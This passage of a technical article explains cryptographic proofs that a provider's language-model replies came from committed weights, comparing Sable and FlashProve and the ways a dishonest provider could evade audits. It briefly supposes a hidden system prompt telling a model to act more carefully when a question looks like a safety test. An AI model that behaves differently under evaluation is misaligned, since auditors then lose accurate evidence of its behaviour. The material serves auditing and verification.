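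The rows at the start of the model come from the embedding table, which is also committed. The auditor knows which tokens the text contains, and so knows which rows of the table the last claim in the chain is about. The provider then proves all the collected claims against the commitments, using random openings of the encoded data.

This last step catches a provider that did correct arithmetic with the wrong weights. Suppose the commitment fixes B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], but the provider changed the 8 to a 9 and computed C = [[19, 24], [43, 54]]. Every sumcheck passes because C is the product of A and the altered matrix. At the same random point as before, the sumcheck ends with a claim that the extended entry of B is 28. The committed matrix gives 16 at that point, so the provider cannot prove the claim.

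### Replacing the auditor's questions with hashes

So far the auditor has had to be present to ask random questions, about 506,000 of them for a 4,096-token Sable proof. A customer or auditor who wanted to check the reply a month later would have to start again.

A method that Fiat and Shamir published in 1986 lets the provider produce the proof without exchanging messages with the auditor. The provider hashes everything it has written so far and uses the result as the next random number, which the auditor would otherwise send. It cannot choose a convenient number, because changing any earlier part of the proof changes the hash. The finished proof is a file that anyone can verify at any time by recomputing the hashes and checking every answer.

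The hash has to cover everything the question is meant to test. If the provider derived the vector r in the matrix test from A and B alone, it could compute r, find that it was (1, 10), and then write the false row (29, 21) into C. Sable hashes the statement first, including the weight commitment and the circuit digest, then adds each message to the hash before deriving the question that tests it.

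### What a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ means

Solberg gives Sable a soundness error of about 2⁻¹⁰³, or 1 in 10³¹. This is an upper limit on the chance that a provider trying to prove a false statement gets a lucky question at any one point in the proof. The chance that an accepted reply is false also depends on how often providers try to cheat.

Retrying matters more once hashes have replaced the auditor, because the provider can fail in private, whereas a live auditor would notice a thousand failed proofs. The provider can change one value, such as a random string that Sable lets it choose at the start, get a new set of questions, and publish a proof only if one succeeds. The theorem's bound therefore depends on how many times the provider evaluates the hash. With Q evaluations, the provider's chance of success is at most about Q·2⁻¹⁰³·⁴, plus a small term for finding two inputs with the same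 hash. A provider that computed a trillion hashes per second for a year would have a chance of about 1 in 400 billion.

Part of the protection comes from the computation that each attempt to cheat requires. Solberg's figure combines the 2⁻⁷³ chance of getting past the random openings with the puzzle that precedes them, which takes about 2³⁰ hash evaluations per attempt. A smaller puzzle, of about 2¹¹ evaluations, protects the lookups.

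The calculation treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a fresh random value for every new input. Sable actually uses BLAKE3, which is a fixed public program, and the bound would no longer apply if somebody found a way to steer its output. Deployed proof systems of the same family rely on similar assumptions about their hash functions.

The mathematics is also weaker at one point, because Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers exactly how Sable tests encoded columns of different lengths together. The analysis instead combines existing theorems step by step. The estimated error of that part is about 2⁻¹⁶³, and it would have to be 2⁶⁰ times larger to become the weakest part of the proof. That margin would absorb a loose estimate, but not a mistake in the argument itself. The soundness error also does not cover mistakes in the verifier's code,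 where one missing range check could let a provider prove a false reply on the first attempt.

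## The proof systems that exist: speed, size and reliability

In 2024, the proof system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model over 2,048 tokens, or about 2.5 tokens per second. By November 2026, FlashProve could prove 110 tokens per second on a much larger model, and Sable could prove 44 tokens per second on a 32-billion-parameter model. Each also used one processor, but a newer one than zkLLM's.

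*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2 November 2026) presents FlashProve, the work of eight researchers from Anthropic, EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and other institutions. They tested it on a 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so some of its layers contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks which ones each token passes through. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and, as Infobae reports, with at most 1,024 tokens of context. According to Help Net Security, it needs one processor with 80 GB of memory and about 290 GB of ordinary memory in the host computer, because the prover loads the weights one layer-sized portion at a time.

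Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai, built Sable for longer texts. Its main test model, Qwen2.5-32B, is dense, so every token uses all the weights. Another test model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. The FlashProve figures in this table come from Help Net Security and Solberg's comparison of the two systems, and the Sable figures are Solberg's own.

| | FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, long text | Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
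| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters in total | 400.7 billion | 32.5 billion | 32.5 billion | 30.5 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 16.2 billion | 32.5 billion | 32.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Processor | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Tokens in one run | 24 texts of 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Time to prove the run | 223 s | 92.5 s | 397.5 s | 84.7 s |
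| Tokens per second | 110 | 44 | 41 | 48 |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB (17.9 MiB) per text | 134.8 MiB | 345.7 MiB | 106.2 MiB |
| Time to verify on one core | 21 s per text | 18.8 s | 40.2 s | 20.2 s |
| Proving time relative to inference | 72 to 94 times | 50 times | 41 times | 17 times |
| Inference used for comparison | vLLM, prompt only | Sable's engine, prompt and 16 new tokens | same | same |
| Hides the weights | yes | no | no | no |

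With 24 threads, FlashProve's verifier takes 17 seconds instead of 21. Neither system's verifier needs a graphics processor.

### Speed and size on a common scale

Solberg divides each proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses. For Sable's 4,096-token proof of Qwen2.5-32B, this gives 92.5 s / (4,096 × 32.5 billion), or 0.69 trillionths of a second. The figure is 0.56 for FlashProve and 30.2 for zkLLM. Some of the improvement over zkLLM comes from hardware, because Solberg's processor has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's.

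Sable does much worse on this measure with its mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 3.4 to 6.3 trillionths. Each token uses only a tenth of the model's weights, but the proof still has to connect all 30.5 billion to the weight commitment, and attention takes the same work however few experts a token uses. FlashProve is about 6 to 11 times more efficient than Sable on a mixture-of-experts model, and it also hides the weights.

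FlashProve's short texts help its speed, because the work of computing attention grows with the square of a text's length. A text of 16,384 tokens requires comparing about four times as many pairs of tokens as four texts of 4,096 combined. Sable took 397.5 seconds for the long text and 253.1 seconds in total for the four shorter ones. The memory of Sable's processor also limits the length. In trials with a shortened model, a text of 32,000 tokens did not fit.

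The difference in proof size is smaller than it looks. Four FlashProve proofs, covering 4,096 tokens in total, take up about 72 MiB, compared with 134.8 MiB for Sable. The contents of Sable's random openings take up 76 MiB of its total, because each of the 153 openings reveals four 4-byte numbers from each of about 32,600 columns.

The proofs also establish different things. A FlashProve proof checks one generated token by default, while a Sable proof checks every token of the reply. FlashProve can optionally check every token by a looser criterion, and Ticong reports that using this option made no measurable difference to speed.

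Sable's proofs are too large to send with every reply. Solberg plans to shrink them by recursion, in which the provider makes a second, much smaller proof that the verifier would accept the first. The first stage would add an estimated 10% to the proving work. So far Solberg has built only the part that proves the hash computations.

### What the overhead figures compare

The ratios in the table have different denominators. FlashProve's developers used the processor time that vLLM, running in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, needs to read a prompt of the same length. Solberg used the time that Sable's own engine needs to run the integer model, including the time to generate 16 tokens.

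Sable's engine does that work in 1.86 seconds, which gives the ratio of 50. SGLang, a widely used engine, takes about 1.06 seconds with 8-bit floating-point weights, which raises the ratio to about 90. SGLang takes 0.46 seconds to process the prompt alone, so Sable's ratio is about 200 on a measure close to FlashProve's.

Proving looks faster relative to inference when the inference engine is slow. Sable's ratio of 17 for Qwen3-30B-A3B is low partly because its engine takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token with that model, about five times as long as with the larger Qwen3-32B. For the prompt alone, the ratio is 41.

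The ratio of proving time to inference time also depends on the length of the reply, because generating a token takes longer than reading one, whereas a Sable proof takes about the same time however the text divides into prompt and reply. For a 4,096-token text whose last 512 tokens are the reply, an engine serving one customer at a time generates 27.5 tokens per second and needs about 20 seconds in total, so the proof takes less than five times as long. An engine serving 32 customers together spends only about 2.3 seconds of processor time on each such text, which brings the ratio back to about 40. The higher ratio is more realistic because providers run their processors as full as they can.

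Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token text costs 6.4 cents at $2.50 an hour for the processor, or 4.4 cents per text if one proof covers four. An auditor with 1,000 test prompts of that length could therefore have every reply proved for about $44, with four texts per proof. The 250 proofs would fill 58 GiB and take a little under two hours to verify on one core. A proof that covers several texts reveals parts of each to whoever verifies it, which is harmless when one auditor sent every prompt.

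These sums look manageable for an audit, but proving every reply to every customer would require dozens of times a provider's present hardware. Customers would also have to wait for the proof, since even a 4,096-token proof takes a minute and a half after the reply is complete.

### Systems with less published evidence

Anthropic's technical report, as summarised by Infobae, compares FlashProve with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. FlashProve's developers made the comparison, but the difference is more than 5,000-fold, so their system would probably still be faster even if the test favoured it.

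The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second but has not released its code. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the claim is for Gemma 4 31B and texts of up to 16,000 tokens, and the company has not published its proof system, its parameters or a soundness analysis. The speed is believable, since Sable reaches 41 to 65 tokens per second on a model of nearly the same size. But speed is not evidence of security, which depends on these unpublished details. For example, a system that opened 15 random blocks instead of Sable's 153 would produce proofs faster but be much easier to cheat.

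Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve proves 1,855 tokens per minute, or about 31 per second, and that verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. That proving rate depends on splitting the work across several machines, so it is not directly comparable with the rates for one processor.

FlashProve-Next is meant to prove replies from ordinary floating-point engines. Song reports 450 seconds of processor time for a proof about Qwen3-0.6B, which has about one fiftieth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B. The proof is only 8 MiB, and a Rust verifier checks proofs of that size for one of the system's relations in about 10 milliseconds. Because that time covers only one relation, it is a poor guide to how long checking a whole reply would take.

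### Which programs the auditor has to trust

A proof system has two main programs, the prover and the verifier, and the auditor has to trust only the verifier. Soundness holds even if the provider runs a prover written to cheat. A bug in the prover can make honest proofs fail or, in a system that hides the weights, leak information about them.

Trusting the verifier means accepting that the protocol is sound on paper, that the program carries it out, and that the integer model the protocol describes is the one the auditor has in mind. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable mathematical proofs, to support some of these claims.

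Lean accepts a proof only if a small program, its kernel, can confirm every step from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another.

According to Help Net Security, the team proved in Lean that FlashProve is sound, zero-knowledge and complete (the verifier accepts honest proofs). The team also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The Lean verifier is slow, so the release includes a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The team has no such theorem about the C++ verifier, but the two verifiers agreed on all of its test proofs.

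FlashProve therefore exists in three versions: the paper, the protocol in Lean and the programs that run. The team does not promise that they match. If the Lean version defined a rounding step differently from the paper, Lean would accept a correct proof about a slightly different model. Somebody has to compare the Lean definitions with the paper by hand, and the release includes a visual tool to help. Ticong adds that the repository is labelled an unmaintained research artifact, so an auditor who relied on it might have to fix any bugs without the developers' help.

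An auditor can avoid some of this risk by running the slow Lean verifier on the proofs that matter most. It would be better to prove that the C++ program accepts nothing the Lean verifier would reject, and such a proof may be closer than it was. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using the language model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Proving that two verifiers agree on every input is a different and probably harder task than proving a security property of a library.

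Formal proofs also depend on their assumptions. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes a similar effort for VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems with about 3% more work for the prover. VEIL relied on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments that had not been peer reviewed. Claude formalised the main theorems in Lean, and Dalal considers the result strong evidence that they follow from the stated assumptions, though no substitute for peer review. Dalal also helped develop FlashProve.

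The same caution applies to the 28 Lean modules behind FlashProve-Next. Song reports that they contain no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean, so every theorem stated in them has a complete proof. But the absence of "sorry" doesn't rule out theorems that were never stated in Lean, such as the zero-knowledge argument for the newer prover.

### Why ordinary tests miss a missing check

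FlashProve's two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but how much this shows about their reliability depends on which proofs were tested. In the previous section's rounding example modulo 97, the correct quotient was 8, and only a limit on the quotient's size ruled out 32, 56 and 80. A verifier that failed to check this limit would still accept valid proofs, so only tests with invalid proofs could reveal the error.

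Suppose a programmer leaves that limit out of one verifier. It still accepts every honest proof, because honest proofs contain the quotient 8. If a tester puts random wrong quotients into the proof, the faulty verifier rejects nearly all of them. It wrongly accepts only 32, 56 and 80, and the tester would hit one of these about once in 32 attempts. With Sable's prime in place of 97, only three of 2.1 billion false quotients pass, so a random test would find one about once in 700 million attempts, but a cheating provider would calculate them directly.

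FlashProve uses a much larger prime, just under 2⁶⁴, so sums can grow larger before they wrap around. The larger prime doesn't fix this problem, because the three false quotients exist for any prime of practical size.

Solberg's tests of Sable, which use a small two-layer model, therefore include deliberate forgeries as well as random damage. Some tests alter each message of a proof in turn, use the wrong weights, or change the tokens so that they no longer follow from the random seed, and the verifier has to reject every result. Others construct false values that satisfy a relation modulo the prime but not over the integers. For one of these forgeries, the wrong scaling factor described in the previous section, Solberg also removed the relevant bound from both the prover and the verifier, and the proof then passed. This control shows that the bound caused the rejection, not some unrelated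 fault in the forged proof.

These tests cover the mistakes Solberg thought of. Sable has no machine-checked proof of its protocol, and Solberg lists one as future work. Its verifier is a Python program with a compiled core in C++, and nobody has formally verified either part.

An earlier version of Sable had gaps of this kind, as it lacked two range checks in every layer. Once Solberg knew about the problem, fixing it added little to the proof's size, which grew from 134.1 to 134.8 MiB with the checks and another small change. The attack on private weights by Gong and colleagues relied on the choice of commitment, not on a missing check.

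If the proofs that an auditor has already accepted lack the data for the new check, the auditor can't use the corrected verifier to find out which of them were generated honestly. With open weights, the auditor can still rerun the integer model on a few of the old prompts and compare the tokens. This needs a graphics processor but no proof system, so it also guards against undiscovered verifier bugs.

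### When an honest provider cannot produce a proof

Sable's integer model is undefined when certain intermediate values leave their permitted range, and the prover then has to stop. Solberg looked for such failures in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and benchmark questions, and in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, such as one token repeated 4,096 times or a string of random bytes. None of the three models failed on any of them.

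Under an earlier version of the rounding rules, seven rare tokens caused a failure in Qwen3-32B when they came first in the text, and two did so in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Solberg extended the rules to cover these cases, and the models' predictions and answers on the test texts did not change.

Failures on everyday text are evidently rare, but someone who knows the weights could search for an input that causes one. A provider might then use the failure as an excuse not to prove an awkward reply. With open weights, the auditor can run the integer model on the same prompt to check whether it really fails.

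### What proving time can reveal

The time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights even when the proof itself does not. Infobae reports that Anthropic warns of this risk and left it outside the scope of the current version. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, some combinations of experts might take longer to prove than others, and an observer who timed the proofs for many prompts could then learn something about how the router chooses experts.

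Sable's measurements suggest that proving time reveals much less about the input when the model is dense. A proof took 92.5 seconds for random tokens and 92.3 seconds for encyclopedia text. The times are nearly equal because the prover carries out the same operations whatever the values are.

The leak matters only when the weights are secret, as with a private fine-tuned model. The provider could then release every proof at a fixed time after the request, but every customer would have to wait as long as the slowest case takes.

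## Which parts of an exchange a proof covers

A valid proof supports one exact statement, so an auditor has to know what that statement contains before relying on the proof. In Sable, the statement has five fields: the weight commitment, the decoding policy, the prompt, the reply, and a nonce (a random 256-bit number the client picks for the request). The decoding policy sets the temperature, the maximum reply length and the stop tokens. As Solberg defines the statement, the reply must be exactly what the integer model produces with random numbers derived from the nonce, and it must end where the policy allows.

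If a field were missing, an auditor could draw a false conclusion from a valid proof:

| Missing field | What the auditor might wrongly conclude | What could have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight commitment | The tested weights produced the reply | The provider used other weights |
| Temperature | The reply is the model's first choice | The provider sampled it at a high temperature |
| Maximum length and stop tokens | The model had finished | The provider cut the reply short |
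| Prompt | The reply answers the auditor's question | The model received different text |
| Reply | The customer received the model's output | The provider edited it |
| Nonce | The reply is a random draw | The provider picked it from many |

The auditor should fix every field except the reply, because a provider that sets a field can often get around it.

### The prompt as the model receives it

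The prompt field holds token IDs, which the auditor has to produce from the text using the model's chat template and tokenizer. The same text can correspond to several token sequences. For example, "unsafe" might be one token or two, "un" and "safe", and the model could answer the two versions differently. If the statement contained only text, the provider could choose the split. The provider could also leave out the marker that opens the model's turn, as happened with Kimi K2 because of the vLLM fault.

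A hidden system prompt changes the statement being proved. Suppose the auditor sends 40 tokens and the provider puts 300 tokens of its own instructions in front. A proof for all 340 tokens fails when checked against the auditor's 40-token prompt. The provider could prove the reply for the 40 tokens alone only if the model would have given exactly the same reply without the instructions. Solberg therefore requires that the client receive the full sequence, including any system prompt. The auditor can then read the instructions and repeat the tests with them in place.

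The reply field also holds token IDs, and the proof does not cover what the provider's software does with them afterwards. If a filter rewrites a sentence or a parser drops a tool call, the proof remains valid. To detect such changes, the client has to convert the proved tokens back to text and compare the result with what it received.

### Sampling from a seed the provider cannot choose

At temperatures above zero, Sable hashes the nonce, weight commitment, prompt and decoding policy together to get a seed. It then hashes the seed with each token's position in the reply to get a number u between 0 and 2³⁰ − 1. The integer model gives each candidate token i the weight 4096·exp(−(ℓₘₐₓ − ℓᵢ)/T), rounded to an integer, where ℓᵢ is the token's logit, ℓₘₐₓ is the highest logit and T is the temperature.

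Suppose three tokens have logits of 5, 4.5 and 3, the temperature is 1, and every other token's weight rounds to zero:

| Token | Weight | Probability | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4,096 | 57.4% | 0 to 4,095 |
| B | 2,484 | 34.8% | 4,096 to 6,579 |
| C | 554 | 7.8% | 6,580 to 7,133 |

The weights add up to 7,134. If u is 671,088,640, which is 0.625 of 2³⁰, the model multiplies 7,134 by 0.625 and rounds down to 4,458. That number is in B's range, so the reply must continue with B. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights would be 4,096, 1,507 and 75, and the same u would select A.

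A provider that could choose the seed would need about 13 tries on average to get token C. It could also generate a hundred complete replies and return the safest one with a valid proof. The client's nonce prevents this if the client also fixes the policy. The seed depends on the policy, so a provider that could change the maximum length from 512 to 513 would get a new draw.

An auditor who wants 20 independent replies to one prompt needs 20 different nonces, since the same nonce would produce the same reply. The auditor also needs to know who chose the nonces, because a provider that publishes its own proved replies may have picked both the prompts and the nonces to make the model look good.

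With greedy decoding the nonce has no effect on the reply, so a provider can store a proof and return it whenever the prompt recurs. Solberg calls this harmless, which is true for a single reply but less so when an auditor reuses test prompts. The provider could answer those prompts from storage, with valid proofs, while serving everyone else a cheaper model. New prompts would force it to run the real model again.

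Sable's sampling rule also excludes some replies. It rounds any weight below one half to zero, so the model never picks a token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the top one. If a rare harmful answer can begin only with such a token, no number of proved samples will reveal it. Sable also has no setting for penalising repeated tokens, so a host that applies such a penalty generally can't prove its usual replies.

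### Where the reply stops

Suppose a model answers a medical question with "Yes, but only under supervision", and the provider returns only "Yes". The model did produce that token first, so the shortened reply would pass a proof that covered each returned token but not whether the model stopped there.

To prevent the provider from cutting a reply short, Sable requires the last token to be a stop token unless the reply has reached its maximum length. No earlier token may be a stop token, so the provider also can't continue past the point where the model stopped. The client has to set the maximum, because otherwise the provider could declare a maximum of one token and prove only the first token of a longer reply, such as "Yes". Solberg notes that in FlashProve, a truncated reply still passes verification as a shorter reply.

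The length rule also makes it harder for an auditor to save money by proving several exchanges together. A batched Sable statement has one policy and one nonce, and its prompts must all be the same length, as must its replies. Replies rarely stop after the same number of tokens, so the auditor would have to group them by length or set a maximum that all of them reach.

### How many tokens a proof checks

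FlashProve's default policy, unlike Sable's proofs, leaves most of a reply unchecked. The proof shows only that one token is the integer model's top choice given the preceding text, which it does not verify. A provider could therefore generate the first 199 tokens of a reply with a cheap model and only the 200th with the right one. As Ticong points out, verifying part of a reply does not authenticate the rest.

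An auditor could ask for proofs at several positions, chosen at random after the reply has arrived. If 30% of the tokens differ from the right model's top choice, one check finds a difference 30% of the time, and ten checks find at least one 97% of the time. But if the provider changed a single token in a 200-token reply, ten checks would find it only 5% of the time.

Checking all 200 positions separately would take about half an hour of processor time at FlashProve's batched speed of roughly nine seconds per proof. Without batching, it would probably take much longer. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on another verification method that shares the Llama model's name, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt.

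FlashProve's optional, looser policy covers a whole stored reply in one proof. Under this policy, a token can pass without being the top choice if it falls within configured limits. Ticong notes that passing this check does not establish how the text was generated. Even a reply written by a person would pass if every token stayed within the limits, so the auditor needs to know those limits.

Neither policy checks sampling. Infobae reports that FlashProve's proofs cover deterministic decoding only. In the example with three tokens, a correct sampler picks C about once in 13 draws, and the default policy would reject C every time. The looser policy might accept C, but that would not show that the promised random number selected it.

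### Refusing to answer or to prove

If the model writes that it cannot help with a request, those words are ordinary reply tokens and the provider can prove them. If a separate filter blocks the request, the refusal message does not come from the model, so the provider generally has no true Sable statement to prove about it. A provider can also withhold the reply or send it without a proof.

When replies are sampled, a provider that has the nonce can generate the reply, read it, and, if it would look bad, refuse to return it by reporting an error. If the client tries again with a fresh nonce, the provider gets a new sample.

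Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 20% of samples and the provider refuses to return any of those replies. An auditor who keeps retrying will need about 125 requests to collect 100 replies. All 100 will be harmless and have valid proofs, so the auditor would report a rate of 0%. Solberg suggests counting the refusals for each prompt. With 25 refusals in 125 requests, the auditor can say only that the rate of dangerous advice is between 0% and 20%.

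Solberg also suggests that the client withhold the nonce until the provider has committed to answering. The provider must then accept the request before it can know what the reply will be. It can still break its commitment, but the client will have a record that it did.

The auditor also has to distinguish these refusals from ordinary faults. Solberg's test results make numerical failure an unlikely cause of repeated refusals. An outage is more plausible, but it should affect harmless prompts too. If the provider refuses to prove replies to sensitive prompts much more often than replies to harmless prompts of the same length, it is probably choosing which replies to prove.

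FlashProve-Next would record some refusals. Song allows an empty reply in only three cases: the length limit leaves no room for one, a public policy code shows that a filter blocked the request before the model ran, or the client cancelled. The design also includes public refusal rules and a log of outages. It aims for an honest prover to fail on at most about one reply per million. Meeting that target also protects closed weights, because failures that depend on values inside the model would gradually reveal information about those values.

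### Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

Many providers want to keep their system prompts private, but Sable's verifier needs to see every token the model received. The provider would also have to reveal any reasoning the model wrote before its answer, since those tokens are part of the reply.

In FlashProve-Next, the provider commits to its hidden prompts and includes that commitment in the public identifier for the model. It pads the prompts to a fixed length and mixes in a random value. Without the random value, anyone could guess a likely prompt, hash it and check whether the result matched the commitment. Each proof shows that the provider assembled the model's input from the committed prompt and the client's request, using a committed template, so the provider can't add extra text.

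The auditor learns that every reply with the same identifier used the same hidden prompt, so tests run through the API used the prompt that customers get. But that prompt could tell the model to be more careful when a question looks like a safety test. The auditor can't rule this out without reading the prompt, and can't investigate by rerunning an open-weight model on the same input, because the prompt is part of that input. A new identifier does not necessarily mean a new prompt, because the provider also needs a new identifier when it replaces its secret sampling key.

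The proof treats hidden reasoning, visible text and tool calls as one sequence of generated tokens. The public statement includes the number of reasoning tokens that the API reports, but not their content. If the provider uses another model to summarize the reasoning, the first version of the system does not cover the summary it shows. A proof also does not show that information returned by an outside tool is true.

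In a conversation with several turns, the provider returns the hidden reasoning to the client in encrypted form, with a hash that links each turn to the one before. The provider then can't replace the reasoning from an earlier turn without being detected. The client has to keep the latest hash to detect whether the provider has gone back to an older version of the conversation.

Song's sampling rule uses one nonce from the client and one from the provider. The provider's nonce stops clients from learning about the logits by reusing their own nonce, but it also lets the provider generate several replies and keep the one it prefers. Song notes that the system does not prevent this, so a proved reply may not be a fair random draw.

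FlashProve-Next also checks only a random selection of the generated tokens, 105 by default. Its guarantee applies when at least half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 200-token answer, and the provider replaces the entire answer. The replaced tokens are all the customer sees, but they make up only 9% of the generated tokens, which is below the threshold. All 105 checks would miss them about once in 22,000 attempts, and a provider can retry in private. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 691 checks of the generated tokens and 6.6 times as much computation for the whole proof, and the guarantee would still not cover this example.

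## The gap between the integer model that is proved and the floating-point model that is served

Sable and FlashProve prove replies from an integer model, but providers normally serve open-weight models in floating-point arithmetic. An honest provider that generated a reply with an ordinary engine and the right weights would usually be unable to prove every token exactly. A similar mismatch affects the auditor's tests, which normally run on the floating-point model, while the proof concerns the integer one.

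### Why floating-point inference is not one fixed function

BF16, the 16-bit format in which developers release many open weights, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

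Engines usually keep running sums in a 32-bit format with 24 significant bits and round to BF16 afterwards. This makes the errors much smaller but does not remove them, since 2²⁴ + 1 still rounds to 2²⁴. A model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and each layer's rounding errors carry into the next.

The order of the additions depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the processor. One kernel may add a list from start to finish, while another may split the list, add the parts on separate cores and combine the totals. In BF16, adding the list 256, 1, 1, 1 from start to finish gives 256, but adding each half separately and combining the totals gives 258. A new processor or engine version can bring a new kernel. The order can also change with the batch, the set of requests an engine processes together. A batch of 32 requests may keep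 every core busy, but for a single request the engine may split each sum to use the idle cores.

In a September 2025 study, the AI company Thinking Machines argued that outputs vary mainly because the batch size changes with the load on the server. Customers cannot control that load, which depends on how many other people are sending requests at the time. Servers that use CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem. The company also argued against a common explanation, that outputs vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025) quotes the study's observation that a typical forward pass usually has no step where cores add to a shared total as they finish.

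The 80 different outputs from 1,000 greedy runs also come from this study. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's summary, reports that all the runs matched when the kernels added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. That supports the batch-size explanation, since unpredictable core timing would still have produced differences.

These small errors change the text when two tokens are nearly tied. Neighbouring BF16 numbers around 17 are 0.125 apart, so an engine that stores logits in BF16 turns both 17.27 and 17.30 into 17.25. An error of one step in either logit then decides which token greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that token. If errors change the chosen token at one position in 1,000, a reply of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one such change.

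A proof needs a single correct result to check against. Solberg argues that a proof of floating-point inference would first have to fix the order of every sum, which current kernels do not do. Song proposes checking each operation against rounding limits instead. Sable and FlashProve replace the floating-point model with an integer one.

### How the conversion produces an integer model

In Sable's integer model, the inputs to nearly every matrix product are integers between −127 and 127. The numbers in a token's row share one scale, the smallest power of two that fits them all into this range. The row (300, −41, 7, 90) has a scale of 4 and becomes (75, −10, 2, 23), which represents (300, −40, 8, 92).

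A single very large number can reduce the smaller numbers in its row to 0. If the row had 16,000 in place of 300, the scale would have to be 128 and the row would become (125, 0, 0, 1), losing the −41 and the 7. Large language models do produce such outliers, so the conversion program applies a random rotation to spread them out. It replaces a row x with xR and the weight matrix W with RᵀW, where R is a rotation matrix. Since (xR)(RᵀW) = xW, the model still computes the same function in exact arithmetic. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the pair (16,000, 0) into two numbers of about 11,300, and a rotation over 5,120 positions spreads an outlier much more thinly.

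The engine can then add the products exactly. The longest sum in Qwen2.5-32B has 27,648 terms, each at most 127² = 16,129, so the total stays below 446 million and fits in a 32-bit integer. The scale of the inputs depends only on the row and the scale of the weights only on the column, so the engine can leave both out of the sum and apply them once at the end, with a fixed rounding rule. Batching does not affect the result, and Solberg's own engine computes each sequence in a batch exactly as it would alone.

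Between layers, the integer model stores each row in 24-bit numbers, which lose much less precision than the 8-bit inputs. Queries, keys and values have only 8 bits, and their scales do not adapt to each token. The conversion program sets these scales in advance by calibrating on 1,024 tokens from a technical document. It also runs every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a text, because some tokens produce far larger numbers in that position than in any other. For Qwen3-32B, this check led the program to cut the fractional bits in the rows between layers from ten to eight.

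The conversion program still uses floating-point arithmetic to rotate the weights and choose their scales, and Solberg acknowledges that other hardware could round a rare tie differently. Two runs produced identical models, but an auditor who runs the conversion on a different processor might get a weight commitment that doesn't match the published one. If the developer also publishes the integers, the auditor can compare the two sets and check whether only a few entries differ, each by 1.

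### What the conversion costs in accuracy

Solberg compared the integer model with the BF16 release and with two 8-bit formats that providers already use, FP8 (8-bit floating-point numbers) and SmoothQuant INT8 (8-bit integers, with scales adjusted to reduce outliers). Solberg simulated the rounding of both 8-bit formats inside a BF16 model.

One measure of the gap is perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better. On WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopaedia articles, BF16 Qwen2.5-32B has a perplexity of 5.151 and the integer model has 5.580, so the geometric mean of pᵢ falls from 19.4% to 17.9%.

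The comparison used 296,815 positions of WikiText-2 text, all 14,042 questions in MMLU, and 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Greedy agreement is the share of text positions at which a version's top-ranked next token matches BF16's.

| Model | Version | Perplexity above BF16 | Greedy agreement | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
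| | FP8 | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | INT8 | 1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| | Integer model | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | | | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | 0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | INT8 | 1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
| | Integer model | 6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | | | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | 0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | INT8 | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
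| | Integer model | 1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer model does worse than both 8-bit formats on every measure for all three models, but its benchmark losses are small compared with its loss of agreement. For Qwen2.5-32B, the first choice changes at 13.7% of positions, but the share of positions where it matches the actual text falls only from 62.0% to 60.4%. Many of the changes must therefore replace a wrong choice with another wrong one or with the right one.

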